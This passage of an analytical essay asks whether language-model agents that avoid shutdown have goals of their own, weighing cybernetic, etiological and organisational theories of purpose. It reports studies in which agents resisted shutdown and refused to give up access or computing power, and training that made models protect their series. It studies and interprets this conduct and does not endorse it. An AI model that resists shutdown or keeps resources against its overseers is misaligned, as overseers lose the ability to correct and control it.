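| Bacterium | Is there a goal? | yes, keeping certain variables within limits | yes, what helped its ancestors to reproduce | yes, maintaining itself |
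| | Whose is it? | the bacterium's | the bacterium's | the bacterium's |
| | Is survival part of it? | yes, if those variables keep it alive | yes, as a means to reproduction | yes, it is the goal |
| Gridworld agent | Is there a goal? | yes, collecting coins | yes, whatever earned reward | only an extrinsic one |
| | Whose is it? | the agent's | the agent's, through its own learning | its designers' |
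| | Is survival part of it? | only as a means | only as a means | no |
| Language-model agent | Is there a goal? | yes, a number of answers | yes, finishing tasks or raising scores | only an extrinsic one |
| | Whose is it? | the agent's | the model's, through its training | its users' and developers' |
| | Is survival part of it? | only as a means, on present evidence | depends on what training rewarded | no |

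In the cybernetic view, a goal always belongs to the system itself, because the view identifies goals from behaviour and has no separate test for ownership. López-Díaz and Gershenson see this as a fault. They argue that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but that the norms governing it have different origins, and that a theory that ignores these origins can't distinguish a system's own norms from those a user imposes.

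The other two theories disagree most clearly about the trained agents. On the etiological view, learning can give an agent its own goals even if its designers chose the reward, although we could use Millikan's notion of derived functions to trace the same goals back to the designers. On the organisational view, learning makes no difference to ownership unless the agent also maintains what it runs on. The two views would each give the opposite answer about a living cell that biologists had just built from scratch, because it would maintain itself but have no history of selection.

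The organisational view can allow for intermediate cases. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a virus on its own can't regenerate what it needs to continue, so it isn't autonomous, but inside a host it can take part in processes that resemble those of an agent. A language-model agent depends on a company's servers in a somewhat similar way. A doctor can predict how an infection will spread without deciding whether the virus has a goal of its own.

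### Whether ownership predicts behaviour

Within a single task, who owns the goal seems irrelevant to predicting what an agent will do, because nothing in the decision inequality depends on who chose the goal. Two agents with the same weights and expectations will both interfere, even if one got its goal from a user's request and the other from years of looking after itself. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the incentive for self-preservation to an agent's objective, not to a survival instinct.

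However, whether a goal is the agent's own might predict how the agent behaves when its task changes. A goal that came from a request should stop influencing the agent once the request no longer applies. If survival were the agent's own goal, the agent should avoid shutdown during any task, and also when it has none.

The evidence for such a pattern is mixed. The models that allowed shutdown after the maths task don't show it, although a small weight on survival could have gone unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues found more consistency when they compared 12 scenarios and their variants with 34 others. The models that showed the most self-preservation in one set tended to do so in the other (the rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order). Something in the models themselves therefore seems to carry over from one task to the next.

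But we shouldn't conclude that it is a goal of surviving. A model might rank high in both sets of scenarios because it gives little weight to requests to stop, or a lot of weight to whatever task it has. Nahas describes a similar warning by the psychologist Floyd Allport, who coined "teleonomy" for the study of personality two decades before Pittendrigh used it. Allport argued that a trait such as kindness is only a convenient way to predict what someone will do, and that we have no right to treat it as a cause inside the person.

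The kinds of decision that agents resisted also suggest something other than a simple wish to survive. Agents showed self-preservation most often, in 69% of episodes, when someone asked them to give up access or computing power, which are useful for almost any task. Requests to accept shutdown or deletion ranked near the middle, though an agent that cared above all about continuing to exist should have resisted those most. The comparison is rough because the scenarios also differ in other ways.

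The prediction also has a problem, because "own" can mean two things. For Nicholson and Jaeger, it concerns where a goal comes from and whom it serves. But whether avoidance persists across tasks depends on where the goal is stored. A goal in the transcript disappears with the transcript, while a goal in the weights is present in every run, even if developers put it there. The table assumes that nothing outweighs the goal and shutdown during a task would leave the work undone.

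| What the agent's behaviour depends on | Its own goal, by Nicholson's standard? | Avoids shutdown during a new, unrelated task? | Avoids shutdown with no task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's earlier request | no | no | no |
| A trained disposition to finish any task | no | yes | no |
| A trained weight on continuing to run | no | yes | yes |
| Maintaining itself, as an organism does | yes | yes | usually |

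The third row matters most. An agent could avoid shutdown in every situation because its training favoured doing so, without having any goal of its own in Nicholson's sense. Hao and Ho showed that outsiders can easily install a lasting concern. Without extra training, models almost never included the archive of earlier versions in their series when they chose what a new deployment should keep. Training them on statements that "I" refers to the series raised this rate by 71 percentage points.

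Intrinsic purpose does not guarantee avoidance either. Jaeger acknowledges that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves for their offspring or other relatives. So avoidance that persists across tasks is evidence of a lasting disposition, but not of a goal that is the agent's own in the biological sense.

Intrinsic purpose may predict repair better than it predicts avoidance. A cell replaces its worn-out parts even when nothing threatens it, whereas an agent trained to give weight to continuing might react only to threats it reads about. Experimenters could let an agent's stored files slowly deteriorate, without warning it or giving it a task that depended on them, and see whether it checked and restored them. A positive result wouldn't be conclusive, because developers could train an agent to make such repairs. We would also have to find out whether the agent's continued existence depended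 on the repairs.

### What causes the behaviour, and what it is for

The theories disagree partly because they answer different questions. The instrumental view answers the causal question, and so does the self-representation view when it holds that changing a model's self-concept will change what it resists.

The cybernetic view has a causal and a non-causal version. Ashby described a mechanism, but the 1943 essay says that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality". The essay may only have been classifying behaviour. Similarly, Pittendrigh meant teleonomy as a way of describing how organisms are directed towards ends without treating those ends as causes.

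The etiological view explains what a disposition is for and how the weights came to be as they are. But it doesn't identify what produces the behaviour in a given run, since the accidental copy of o3 would behave the same way without that history.

For organisms, the organisational view can also explain why a part exists. Nahas prefers an account on which goals explain behaviour without causing it. For present language-model agents, the organisational view doesn't explain what causes shutdown avoidance. It implies only that the avoidance isn't for the sake of a self-maintaining system of their own. The view could help explain a future agent's behaviour if the agent's work were part of the reason its weights still existed.
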